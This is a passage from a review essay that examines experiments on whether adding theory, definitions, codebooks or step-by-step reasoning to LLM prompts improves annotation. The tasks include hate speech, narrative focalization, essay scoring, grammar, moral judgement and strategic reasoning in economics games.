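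One possible reason is the prompt's wording. Pichler and Pagel summarise the reality principle in one short sentence, which says that what is factual in our world is also true in the story. The prompt quoted Lewis's formal version, which requires the model to compare possible worlds by how much each differs from the actual one. The formal version identifies the right rule but is harder to apply. A prompt with the short version might have done better, but we can't tell from this experiment.

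### What a plain prompt still explains

A theory prompt can add less when the plain prompt already explains more of the theory. Hicke and colleagues' shortest prompt did nearly as well as their original, so they suggested that GPT-4o had learned focalization in pretraining. The shortest prompt omits the definitions of the three modes, but it still defines focalization as "the perspective through which narrative information is provided", names the modes, and keeps the rule that speech in quotation marks counts as external.

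That rule is probably the hardest part of the scheme to guess. The human readers did not have it for their first 96 paragraphs, and some of their disagreements were about this point. The three definitions therefore added little to a prompt that already explained the general idea and that rule. The comparison does not show how GPT-4o would have done with the names alone.

Neither version contained the rules that settled the hard cases. After discussing their disagreements, the readers agreed to call a passage internal if a word such as "saw" or "heard" marked a character's perception, even when any onlooker could have observed the same thing. They also agreed to call a character's thoughts internal when they appear as ordinary narration. The definitions in the prompt leave both cases open, so they could not have taught GPT-4o these decisions, whatever it had learned before.

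Hicke and colleagues tested six prompts on 256 paragraphs. The five alternatives to the original scored between 79.8% and 84.5%, and the lowest-scoring one kept all three definitions. Incidental changes in wording therefore affected the score more than removing the definitions did. They also changed many individual labels. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.94 when GPT-4o answered the same prompt three times, but 0.74 across the six prompts. At least for the best versions, the label changes corrected roughly as many errors as they introduced.

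The overall score could also have hidden an effect on omniscient narration, because it is a weighted F1 and about two-thirds of the paragraphs had internal focalization. With the full definitions, GPT-4o's F1 was 89% on internal focalization but only 36% on zero focalization (omniscient narration). Hicke and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the shortest prompt, so the paper doesn't show whether the definitions helped with the mode on which GPT-4o scored lowest.

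In an earlier experiment, Pichler and Pagel gave models a revised theory of focalization in increasing detail, but the models kept using the concept they already had. This suggests another reason why accuracy may not change, since a model that keeps using its own concept will score about the same with and without definitions, whether that concept is right or wrong.

*LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) started with a prompt that contained just the task description and the names of the codes, on the reasoning that a model could then succeed only if it had seen something similar before. Later prompts added formal definitions and then the labels that other annotators had chosen. As the title indicates, the models did poorly on security-specific comments. A gain from adding the other annotators' labels would be hard to interpret,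 since a model can copy them.

In a much larger test, *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) had four models rate 12,100 English essays by language learners. The prompt contained the original 375-word scoring rubric, a 78-word summary of it, or only the instruction to rate the essay from 0 to 5. Yoshida converted the ratings to low, medium or high and measured their agreement with experts' ratings using quadratically weighted kappa. This version of Cohen's kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so rating a high essay low counts four times as much as rating it medium.

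The full rubric beat the short one by less than 0.01 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, and there were enough essays for even these gaps to be statistically significant. For GPT-4o-mini, the two rubrics did not differ significantly. We can therefore be fairly confident that the extra 297 words barely helped these models. All three did significantly better with either rubric than with none.

Having some rubric may help mostly because it explains the scale. Yoshida counted a 3 as medium and anything above it as high. In the short rubric, a 3 is for an essay that covers the topic but lacks depth or clarity. Without a rubric, a model might rank the essays perfectly and still score them inaccurately because it gives a 4 to every decent one, and a few lines are enough to fix that. The prompt without a rubric may also have been at a disadvantage because the template that Yoshida printed for all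 three conditions includes an instruction to rate the essay "based on the rubric below".

Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse as the rubric got longer, because its ratings rose and moved further from the experts'. Yoshida suggests that the longer prompt may have impaired its performance, as happens with some models. A detailed rubric had room to help all four models, since their kappas were around 0.6 and two experts typically reach 0.8 to 0.9. All four are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Yoshida warns that reasoning models may behave differently.

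### Effects that a single score hides

How researchers measure agreement can affect whether a prompt appears to help. In *Comparing Zero-Shot Large Language Model Prompting with Human Coding of Theory Concepts*, Keith, Pavlik and colleagues used 67 student papers on four theories of crime. For each concept in a theory, a model judged whether the student had listed it, tried to define it, and defined it correctly. One concept was "attachment", which in social control theory means how much a person cares about conventional others, whose disappointment deters that person from crime.

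Keith and colleagues used a plain prompt that asked the question and named the theory, and four variations that each added one thing: a role as a teaching assistant, the theorist's name, the correct definition of the concept, or detailed marking instructions. Four models answered 60,060 prompts in total. The researchers counted the concepts that the model credited in each paper and correlated these totals with the human graders' totals.

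The type of prompt had no significant effect on the correlations with the graders (p = 0.136). Its partial eta squared, which compares the variation due to one factor with the unexplained variation, was 0.03. The figure was 0.19 for the choice of model and 0.39 for both the kind of judgement and the theory the students wrote about. These correlations were 0.75 for listing concepts, 0.67 for defining them and 0.56 for defining them correctly.

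But a model that credits every student with two more concepts than the graders did still correlates perfectly with them. Keith and colleagues therefore also measured bias, and found that adding definitions reduced the models' overcounting from 14.2% of the available concepts with the plain prompt to 7.9%. For a theory with six concepts, that is a drop from about 0.9 extra concepts per paper to about 0.5, which would matter to a teacher who used the counts as marks.

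Although definitions reduced bias, they led to slightly more total errors than the teaching-assistant role, and Claude Sonnet 4 went from overcounting to undercounting. Definitions appeared to help a little when the model had to judge whether a student's definition was correct, and to hurt when it only had to notice that the student had mentioned the concept. Perhaps a definition in the prompt leads a model to require one from the student. The choice of model mattered far more. Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed with the graders on 13% of concepts and GPT-4.1 Mini on 26%. The graders didn't record their own disagreements before reaching consensus, so we don't know how much lower the error could go.

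Definitions of hate speech have equally mixed effects. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested three small open models on three collections of 3,901 texts each. HateCheck consists of artificial test sentences, Learning from the Worst of examples that people helped to make difficult, and Measuring Hate Speech of real posts from social media. The table shows macro F1, in percent, without a definition and then with the definition that belongs to each collection:

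| Model | HateCheck | Learning from the Worst | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 84.8 → 76.7 | 72.1 → 73.9 | 75.9 → 74.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.6 → 75.1 | 56.1 → 53.8 | 79.1 → 77.1 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 72.2 → 76.0 | 61.0 → 62.4 | 74.2 → 74.8 |

The definition lowered the score in five cases and raised it in four. On average it lowered the score by about one point, but that average describes none of the models well. Flan-T5 scored higher with the definition on every collection, while Mistral always scored lower. Llama's large loss on HateCheck may be an artefact, because Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama had seen HateCheck in training. If so, its score without a definition partly reflects memory.

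When the prompt included a definition, Llama missed less hate speech but flagged more harmless texts. Moderators who want to catch as much hate speech as possible might accept that trade even if F1 falls.

Melis and colleagues also broke 20 existing definitions, two of them written by chatbots, into 14 elements and recombined most of these to see which mattered. Mistral benefited from a clause explaining that hate speech can be implicit, for example through irony or stereotypes. The definition that worked best for Mistral included this clause and raised its score from 78.6 to 81.7 on HateCheck and from 56.1 to 62.2 on Learning from the Worst. A clause about exceptions, saying that an attack on someone's personality or opinions is offensive but not hate speech, cut Mistral's error rate on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech from 35% to 23%, but also made it miss more hate speech with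 disguised spelling.

Finding the clause that helps a given model takes labelled examples. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 20 people revised their labelling prompts over four or more rounds without correct answers to check against. Only nine of them improved the model's accuracy.

*Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti et al., 2024) compared three definitions of hate speech in the prompt, taken from the dataset, the Macedonian Wikipedia and the Merriam-Webster dictionary. The test set was 500 posts from the social network Gab, half of them hateful. Llama 3 had an F1 of 0.67 with the dataset's definition, 0.70 with the dictionary's and 0.78 with Wikipedia's, which was the most detailed. Mistral did best with the dictionary's (0.58) and worst with Wikipedia's (0.53), and the small model Phi-3 barely varied. Every prompt included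 a definition, so the experiment cannot show whether including one helps.

Korre and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on their internal knowledge than on the definition, but their results only partly support this. Switching between the dataset's definition and Wikipedia's changed Llama's answer on 54 of the 500 posts, a substantial effect for a change of definition. Some of these changes came from refusals, which they counted as "not hateful". Llama declined to answer for 5% of posts with the dictionary definition and 1% with Wikipedia's.

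### Agreement with the labels is not use of the theory

Even when a theory prompt improves agreement with human labels, the model may not have used the theory to reason. Pita calls a labelling process "theory-naive" when it does not use the relations the theory specifies.

Pita illustrates this with a robot and a boy who find an inscription in a cave. The inscription mentions three people who walked a deep path, a stone that closed behind them and their last breath, and it tells the reader to follow their names. The robot sees words about death and concludes that the inscription is a warning. The boy has learned that a warning turns the reader away from the dead, while a consecration keeps the dead present and continues their path. By that test, the inscription is a consecration. In a cave where most inscriptions about death were warnings, the robot would usually agree with the boy without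 ever checking what distinguishes a warning from a consecration.

Something like this is possible in the focalization study. Hicke and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on the words and two-word phrases in 300 labelled paragraphs. It does not model the narrator, yet its F1 was 71.8%, although it never correctly identified zero focalization. GPT-4o's F1 was much higher, at 84.8%, so it was probably doing more than counting words, but the score doesn't show what else it was doing.

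HateCheck includes sentences that look hateful but are not, some of which quote a hateful statement in order to condemn it. Llama 3 was the most accurate of the three models on HateCheck overall, but Melis and colleagues report that it got 93.75% of these quoting sentences wrong. No reasonable definition of hate speech covers them, and Llama appears to have reacted to the quoted words.

A model can also score well without closely following the definition in its prompt. In a further test by Korre and colleagues, Llama 3 reached an F1 of 0.74 with a definition from Syrian law that mentions only race, higher than its score with the much fuller definition from the Gab dataset. A model that applied the Syrian definition literally should not have flagged hatred based on religion or gender. The phrase "hate speech" more likely evoked a broader concept that Llama already had.

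Shortcuts can damage research even when average agreement looks acceptable. Pita describes a study by Ashwin and colleagues in which four models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the nineteen codes, the models' errors varied with who was speaking. For low educational ambition, the errors differed enough between groups to reverse the apparent relationship, so a researcher would have reported a pattern that was not in the interviews. A conventional classifier trained on the same human codes had this problem with only one code, which suggests the task was not simply too hard.

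Pita argues that a researcher needs three things to show that a model uses a theory. The prompt must state each component of the concept, the model must identify the words in the text that satisfy each component, and an explicit rule must combine the components into a label. For "care" in moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic types, the model would answer separately whether a text refers to suffering, whether the welfare of a sentient being is at stake, and whether the writer takes a stance on it. A clinical report of an injury might pass the first two tests but should fail the third. An ordinary theory prompt meets only the first of Pita's requirements, because the model is given the components but returns a single label.

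This procedure is sensible, but it would not establish how the model reaches its label. A model could take a shortcut on each of the smaller questions, or choose a label first and find supporting quotations afterwards. Pita concedes that steps open to inspection can still be the wrong ones, and the paper contains no experiment. Human coders take shortcuts too, and someone who only wants to sort a million posts much like the ones already tested may reasonably settle for agreement. How the model reaches the label matters when the new texts differ from the old ones, or when the researcher wants to draw conclusions about the theory.

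Improving the wording of a codebook does not remove the problem either. *When F1 Is Not Enough* reports that Llama and Gemma, a model from Google, both misapplied the boundary between "assassination" and "other" in a codebook for political violence. Revisions based on Llama's errors raised both models' scores. But a higher score does not establish that the new boundary is correct, and the paper leaves that decision to subject experts.

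The most direct evidence comes from cases in which the theory and the likely shortcut give different labels, such as HateCheck's quoted insults and the swapped definitions that Mishra and colleagues gave to Mistral. Pichler and Pagel's items could serve the same purpose. Their results would be more informative if they reported the statements on which Lewis's three principles disagree separately from the rest, because those are the only statements where getting the label right depends on which principle the model applied. Researchers can also look for the concept in a model's internal activations.

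## Experiments in which theory or definitions did help

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, found that adding theory to the prompt raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on two labelling tasks but hardly at all on a third, with the same models and the same kind of prompt.

### Promises and strategic thinking

All three tasks used messages that people wrote while playing games in economics experiments. In one task, each player chose how much to pay into a common pot, and the model classified each message as a promise or empty talk. The other two tasks used a voting game and a set of coordination games, and the model judged how many steps of strategic reasoning each message showed.

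Economists count these steps with a theory called level-k. Suppose everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick without thinking about the others, so their picks average about 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33, so picks 22.

The plain prompt described the categories in one line. The theory prompt contained the codebook written for human labellers, with full category definitions and the rules of the game. For the strategic tasks it also explained level-k theory. The table shows accuracy, in percent, with the plain prompt and then with the codebook:

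| Model | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 73.2 → 74.2 | 47.4 → 81.3 | 49.6 → 81.0 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 60.9 → 64.3 | 52.5 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 68.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5 → 66.2 | 50.1 → 83.0 | 43.6 → 74.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1 → 63.3 | 53.1 → 70.8 | 38.8 → 64.4 |

When models classified promises, the choice of model accounted for 98% of the explained variation in accuracy. In the voting game, the level of detail in the category definitions accounted for 58%. Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that classifying promises is mostly task recognition, because "promise" is an everyday concept, while level-k is a technical concept that models have to learn from the prompt.

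Adding the codebook's 21 worked examples to the plain prompt raised GPT 5.4's accuracy on promises by 16.6 points, to about 90%. The flat result with the written definitions therefore does not show that GPT 5.4 already shared the labellers' concept of a promise. When it reasoned before answering, the definitions lowered its accuracy, from about 83% with the plain prompt to 73% with the codebook. Perhaps the examples showed how the labellers distinguished a promise from a vague reassurance, which is hard to put into a definition. The two labellers often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48), and the study scored only the messages on which they agreed.

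It is less clear what the codebook supplied on the strategic tasks. GPT 5.4's training data almost certainly covered level-k theory, but a general account of the theory does not specify what a level-2 message looks like in a particular voting game. Without the category definitions, a description of the voting game helped little or did harm, but it helped when the prompt also explained the theory. When the prompt included the full definitions, the theory and the game description added little for the two larger models.

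Reasoning could not replace the codebook either. With the plain prompt, it lowered GPT 5.4's accuracy by 11.5 points in the voting game. It raised accuracy by 19.7 points in the coordination games, but accuracy was still 12 points lower than with the codebook. The limit here looks like missing knowledge of the researchers' scheme for applying the theory to their games.

The conditions favoured a codebook, because the messages covered a narrow subject and the researchers could describe the whole experiment in the prompt. Even so, the headline figure is for GPT 5.4 alone, which agreed with the labellers 82–88% of the time, a range that includes the worked examples. The other three models scored between 68% and 87%.

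### Ordinary words with special definitions

A plain prompt that asks for a "level" from 0 to 3 is obviously incomplete, but a missing definition is easier to overlook when the label is an ordinary word like "protest". A human labeller might ask whether strikes count, but a model returns a plausible label anyway. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, call this "silent failure".

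A researcher can specify a concept by its name alone, by a dictionary definition, or by a stipulative definition, which fixes a meaning for one particular purpose. Social scientists usually need a stipulative definition. For example, ACLED, a project that records political violence and protest around the world, counts an event as a protest only if it has at least three participants, and excludes online protests and events where the protesters are violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, has no minimum size and includes both online and violent protests. Some definitions are even further from ordinary usage. According to *Codebook LLMs* (2024), one dataset on political violence in Pakistan excludes non-violent protests, so a model that used the everyday meaning would wrongly include peaceful marches.

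A better model does not solve this problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 news articles describe protests in the everyday sense, and 30 of those protests are violent. A researcher who wants to count only peaceful protests should find 70. If the researcher just writes "protest" in the prompt, a perfect reader will find 100, and improving a weaker model will bring its count closer to 100. Halterman and Keith found the same pattern in simulations. Statistical corrections based on human labels did not remove the bias when the human labellers had the same incomplete codebook. Halterman and Keith did not test prompts on real texts, so they predict where definitions should help but did not measure how much.

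Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, measured how much the wording of a codebook matters in psychology. They used GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 to identify gratitude in Reddit posts, and two other concepts in personal reflections by young women with a mental health diagnosis. Those two were positive meaning making, where a person describes a good change that came from a bad experience, and negative core beliefs, which are sweeping negative judgements about oneself, other people or the world.

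The researchers wrote several versions of each part of the prompt: the background, the task, the definition and the rules for borderline cases. They combined these at random into 50 prompts per concept, found the best and worst on one set of texts, and compared them on another. The table shows F1 with the worst prompt and then the best:

| Concept | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.76 → 0.88 |
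| Positive meaning making | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.66 → 0.80 |
| Negative core beliefs | 0.55 → 0.83 | 0.51 → 0.74 |

General prompting techniques helped much less. Adding a persona, such as a clinical psychologist, to the best prompts with worked examples raised the average score by 0.01. Chain of thought slightly lowered it, as did explaining the answers to the worked examples. The worked examples raised the best prompts' scores by only 0.03 on average, but raised the worst prompts' scores by up to 0.26.

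Every prompt contained a definition, so the experiment cannot show how much including one helps. Comparing the best of 50 prompts with the worst exaggerates what a researcher could expect to gain. The best prompt was significantly better than the median one in only two of the six combinations of concept and model.

The better prompts seem to have worked mainly by adjusting how readily the model answered "yes". Anglin and colleagues tested 71 components with GPT-5.4, and only three raised both precision and recall, each by 0.01. Most of the others raised one and lowered the other. For example, a rule that negative statements about "some people" do not count as core beliefs raised precision by 0.11 on average and lowered recall by 0.13. GPT-5.4's best and worst prompts for negative core beliefs both included that rule and a similarly strict one about conditional statements. The best prompt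 balanced them with two lenient rules, one of which counted distrust of people in general as a core belief, while the worst added another strict rule. The best prompt may therefore have conveyed more about how much evidence the human labellers required than about psychology.

Some of those labels would be hard to derive from any definition. For example, the people who labelled the Reddit posts sometimes counted a simple birthday greeting as gratitude, but GPT-5.4 did not.

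### Explaining a grammar rule before applying it

If a model can write the missing explanation itself, its problem was probably not a lack of knowledge. Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Explain-then-Process*, tested this with grammar. One of their examples is a pair of sentences:

- "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes."
- "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes."

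The first sentence is acceptable and the second is not, because "ever" has to be within the scope of a word like "only". Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the wrong sentence. It paraphrased both, which hid the difference in structure, and then judged the paraphrases.

In grammar prompting, a large model first writes a roughly 250-word explanation of one grammatical phenomenon. The model's instructions name the phenomenon and include a few correct and incorrect sentences, which it must not repeat. The researchers then put the explanation above a question about which of two nearly identical sentences is more acceptable. When Sonnet received an explanation of the rule for "ever", it chose correctly.

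The sentence pairs came from three benchmarks: BLiMP for English, SLING for Chinese and RuBLiMP for Russian. Together these cover 150 grammatical patterns. The researchers kept mainly the patterns that GPT-4o had found harder, and used 50 sentence pairs for each. They tested three small models (GPT-3.5, Claude Haiku and a Llama model) and two large ones (GPT-4o and Sonnet). The table shows average accuracy across the three languages, in percent:

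| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 75.0 | 88.0 | 13.0 |
| Chain of thought | 76.2 | 90.7 | 14.5 |
| Explanation | 84.8 | 95.2 | 10.4 |
| Explanation and chain of thought | 90.4 | 96.2 | 5.8 |

The gap between the large and small models fell from 13.0 to 5.8 points partly because of a ceiling effect, since the large models could gain at most 12 points. The explanation alone removed 60% of the large models' errors but only 39% of the small models' errors. In English, where the large models had the most room to improve, the explanation alone widened the gap from 12.9 to 17.4 points. The small models also needed chain of thought to apply the rule nearly as reliably as the large models.

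The content of the explanation mattered. On the English sentences, GPT-4o scored 78.0% without an explanation, 75.8% with an explanation of an unrelated phenomenon and 90.2% with the relevant one. When the prompt contained the explanations for all the English patterns, accuracy was only 77.8%, so GPT-4o was much better at applying a rule than at finding the relevant one among many.

Sonnet's accuracy in English rose from 79.8% to 90.3% with explanations it had written itself. This is good evidence of an elicitation bottleneck, but the explanations did not draw only on what Sonnet already knew, because the researchers had told it which phenomenon to explain and shown it labelled sentences. The plain prompt included neither. With three labelled pairs and no explanation, Sonnet reached 97.3%.

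Grammar prompting worked best for simple rules. In Chinese, a question that offers alternatives with *haishi* ("or") cannot contain the question particle *ma*. On sentence pairs testing this rule, GPT-3.5 scored 18.7% with the plain prompt and 100% with Sonnet's explanation. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-3.5 must have been following a wrong rule with the plain prompt, perhaps that every question needs a question particle.

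The method failed where a short rule could not contain the necessary facts. Chinese nouns take particular measure words, much as English has "sheets" of paper and "loaves" of bread. A general explanation does not specify which word goes with which noun, and Haiku's accuracy on such pairs fell from 84.0% to 68.6% with Sonnet's explanation. A poor explanation can also lower accuracy. On one English pattern, GPT-3.5 scored 77.3% with the plain prompt and 79.3% with Sonnet's explanation, but 46.7% with one written by OpenAI's o1.

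### Moral theories compared with plain reasoning

Moral theories appear to give similar gains, but not when compared with a prompt that only asks for reasons. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) tested 12 open models with 3 to 123 billion parameters. On four datasets, the models made yes-or-no moral judgements, such as whether it was acceptable to cut in line in a given situation.

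The researchers wrote prompts that paired one of four systems of values with one of eight ethical theories. They tried the combinations on two of the models and used the one with the highest average accuracy on the rest. This prompt paired the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten universal values with care ethics, which emphasises empathy and duties within relationships. The researchers also tested six general methods of reasoning, and the best was reasoning from first principles, in which the model derives its judgement from basic premises. Prompts that focused on consequences or imagined alternatives gave less consistent results.

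Asking for reasons before the answer raised accuracy by 3.6 points over asking only for an answer. Prompting with Schwartz's values and care ethics raised it by 3.7 points, only 0.1 more than the plain request for reasons, even though the researchers had picked this combination as the best partly on the same data. The first-principles prompt raised accuracy by 7.3 points, but it supplied a procedure rather than a particular moral theory.

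Chakraborty and colleagues suggest at one point that small models benefited most and at another that large ones did. Averaging their results for each model shows almost no difference. The table gives the gain over asking only for an answer, in percentage points:

| Model size | Reasons first | Values and care ethics | First principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (3–8 billion parameters) | 2.8 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
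| Medium (12–15 billion) | 3.9 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Large (32–123 billion) | 3.6 | 3.8 | 6.6 |

The values and care ethics prompt did worst on the ETHICS dataset. With it, eight of the twelve models were less accurate than when they simply gave reasons first, and four were less accurate than when they gave no reasons. The test used the part of ETHICS about deontology, the view that morality consists of rules and duties. A prompt about empathy and relationships may have directed the models to considerations that the dataset's labels do not reflect. In a separate example, a model judged a case correctly with both simpler prompts but incorrectly with the theory and with first principles, apparently because it applied abstract principles too rigidly.

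### Knowing about therapy and conducting it

Sinha, Guttal and colleagues (2026), in *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, looked for failures by language models to apply cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change the thoughts behind their distress. Four open models scored between 74.55% and 96% on 220 multiple-choice questions derived from licensing exams.

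The highest scorer, DeepSeek-R1-8B, did worst of the four models in dialogue. In a preliminary study, human experts rated the effectiveness of its replies at 3.53 out of 5. They classified 66.7% of its replies as validation, which means acknowledging the person's feelings, and only 7.4% as Socratic questioning, which helps people examine their own beliefs. These results are consistent with a failure to apply knowledge, but the evidence is limited. Only DeepSeek's difference from Gemma 3, which scored 4.11, was statistically significant, and choosing the right answer in an exam is easier than conducting a conversation.

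The main study left out DeepSeek and tested whether guidance could change how the other three models behaved. For each message from a simulated client, the prompt supplied an analysis of the client's thoughts, emotions and behaviour, along with related clinical concepts. It also described three strategies: validation, Socratic questioning and offering an alternative perspective. The model drafted a reply for each strategy, scored the drafts and chose one.

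The guidance did change some replies. One client claimed to make no mistakes at work and asked how they could be wrong about their coworkers. Without guidance, Gemma 3 praised the client's confidence and suggested they might have blind spots. With guidance, it asked whether they could remember any feedback suggesting room for improvement.

Sinha and colleagues nevertheless describe the overall effect as only about 1.2–1.3%, on a measure they invented called Protocol Leverage Force. This does not mean that 1.2–1.3% of the replies changed. In simplified form, the measure is

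$$F = \frac{w\,\Delta^2}{d + \varepsilon}$$

where $w$ is the weight of the chosen strategy, $\Delta$ is how much the guidance changed the reply's distance in meaning from the client's message, $d$ is the new reply's distance from the model's usual replies, and $\varepsilon$ is a small correction for sensitivity to the prompt's wording. Squaring $\Delta$ makes small numbers much smaller. If $w$ is 1, $\Delta$ is 0.1 and the denominator is 0.5, $F$ is only 2%, although the reply may use an entirely different strategy.

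The models' choices of strategy are easier to interpret. GPT-OSS chose validation in 115 of 140 turns and Mistral in 90, but Gemma 3 chose Socratic questioning in 109. Gemma 3's result fits poorly with the conclusion that all three models remained biased towards validation. However, one reply can both question and validate, and experts still saw strong validation in many of Gemma 3's replies. The study does not report how often each model used each strategy without guidance, so the size of the change is unknown.

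It is also unclear whether the guided replies were better. Experts preferred the model's selected reply to its other drafts in 57.5% of ratings for Gemma 3, but in only 22.2% for Mistral. The experts agreed with each other barely more often than chance. The study covered just 14 simulated clients, and the experts read three conversations.

### Model size, familiarity and unusual definitions

Model size does not consistently predict which models benefit from theory. In the economics study, the codebook helped the larger models about twice as much as the smaller ones in the voting game, but it did not help the larger models on promises. The moral prompts helped models of all sizes about equally. With grammar, small models gained more percentage points from the explanation, while large ones eliminated a greater share of their errors. A weaker model often has more room to improve, but it may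 be less able to use a long or difficult text. Which effect is larger depends on the task.

The grammar results count against familiarity as a predictor, although it seems the better one if we look only at the economics study, where definitions helped with level-k but not with promises. Sonnet knew the grammar rules well enough to write useful explanations, yet its accuracy rose by more than ten points when it received those explanations. The question "Which sentence is more grammatically acceptable?" does not specify which of many rules is relevant, so even a familiar rule can be worth stating. The moral theories were also familiar, but adding them to a request for reasons made almost no difference.

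The third possibility is that theory helps most when the intended definition departs from common usage. This fits the psychology results, where wording mattered most for negative core beliefs, a category that excludes many statements an ordinary reader would call negative beliefs. It also fits the large gains on strategic thinking, since the numbers 0 to 3 mean little without a codebook. But written definitions don't always help when the model's concept differs from the labellers'. For promises, the examples conveyed that difference and the written definitions did not.

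None of these experiments varied familiarity and departure from common usage separately. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, which comes closer to doing so, redefined common words caused more errors than invented ones.

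## Instructions to reason step by step on judgement tasks

Chakraborty and colleagues found that asking a model for reasons improved its moral judgements about as much as giving it a moral theory. The benefit of reasoning varies greatly between judgement tasks, and researchers use "reasoning" to mean several different things.

### Three ways to make a model reason

A researcher who wants a model to decide whether a speech is populist can add "Think step by step" to the prompt, which asks for a chain of thought, or switch on the trained reasoning mode that many current models have. The researcher can also prescribe the steps, for example by having the model quote what the speaker says about the people and the elite before it decides. Prescribed steps can contain part of a theory, because they specify what to look for. If they raise accuracy, the gain may come from the theory rather than the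 reasoning.

Asking a model to reason and training it to reason can have opposite effects. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models predict what share of human labellers would call a post hateful, find an emotion in it, or prefer one chatbot reply to another. They compared DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, trained on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary models built on the same base models. On texts that split the labellers, the reasoning models predicted the split more accurately than the ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the ordinary models for a chain of thought improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons.

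The same was true of predicting the majority label, where the reasoning models did better in 36% of comparisons and a chain of thought helped the ordinary models in 66%. One possible reason is that training on problems with a single right answer makes a model overconfident in one interpretation. But the two kinds of model differ in all their later training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

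### Where chain of thought helped earlier models

Most of the early evidence for chain of thought came from mathematics. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it.

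Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. Chain of thought mainly helped models calculate, which fits the idea that it adds computation rather than information. Deciding whether an essay is original involves little calculation, and most of the essay-scoring results they collected showed no gain. One moral test did show a gain, but each of its questions contains two scenarios, so the model has to make two judgements and then find the option that combines them.

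Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, investigated why reasoning might fail on emotions and morality. They gave six models up to 15 example texts, each with its correct labels and an expert's explanation of them. The models then labelled 100 Reddit comments with seven groups of emotions and 100 other texts with six moral concerns, such as loyalty and purity. Adding explanations to the labelled examples greatly improved the smallest model's emotion labels, but made little difference to the larger models' emotion labels and did not improve any model's morality labels.

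To measure how strongly the models' priors influenced their answers, the researchers scrambled the examples, pairing each text with another text's labels and explanation. The model then has to rely on its prior, as it does with the random labels in the tests of task recognition. They then checked whether the answers given with correct examples were closer to the human labels or to these prior answers.

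Suppose the human labels for a comment are sadness and surprise, and the model answers "sadness, fear" with both the correct and the scrambled examples. One of the paper's measures, the Jaccard score, divides the number of labels that two answers share by the number that appear in either. The model's answer with the correct examples scores 1 against its prior, which is its answer with the scrambled examples, and 1/3 against the human labels. The larger models' answers were generally closer to the prior than to the human labels.

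This comparison exaggerates the pull somewhat, because a model will give the same answer to an easy text with almost any prompt, and human labels for emotions are noisy. Scrambling the explanations changed the larger models' answers less than the smaller models', which is better evidence. The larger models also wrote plausible reasoning whatever the examples contained. On the moral texts, the researchers judged GPT-4o mini's reasoning relevant and plausible 99% of the time with correct examples and 81% with scrambled ones. The explanations were supposed to teach the models to read a text as the labellers did, but the larger models mostly kept their own way of reading it.

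These models are now old, and Sprague and colleagues tested only requests for reasoning. They suggested that progress outside mathematics might require models trained more heavily to reason. Such models are now standard, which has also changed what a request for reasoning can add.

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested step-by-step instructions on 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has a correct answer that a calculation or a chain of facts can often reach, so these are not judgement tasks. Eight models answered every question 25 times under each of several prompts. Compared with an instruction to answer directly, "Think step by step" raised average accuracy in the five non-reasoning models by between 4.4% (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) and 13.5% (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Among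 the reasoning models, it raised accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reasoning models also took 20–80% longer to answer with the instruction.

Chain of thought also made some models less reliable. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%. Even when reasoning step by step helps with hard questions, it can occasionally cause errors on easy ones.

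### When the plain prompt already produces reasoning

Meincke and colleagues also gave the ordinary models the question with no instruction about how to answer. Most wrote some brief reasoning anyway, so adding "Think step by step" changed little. A small difference like this doesn't show that reasoning is useless, because most of the models reasoned under both prompts.

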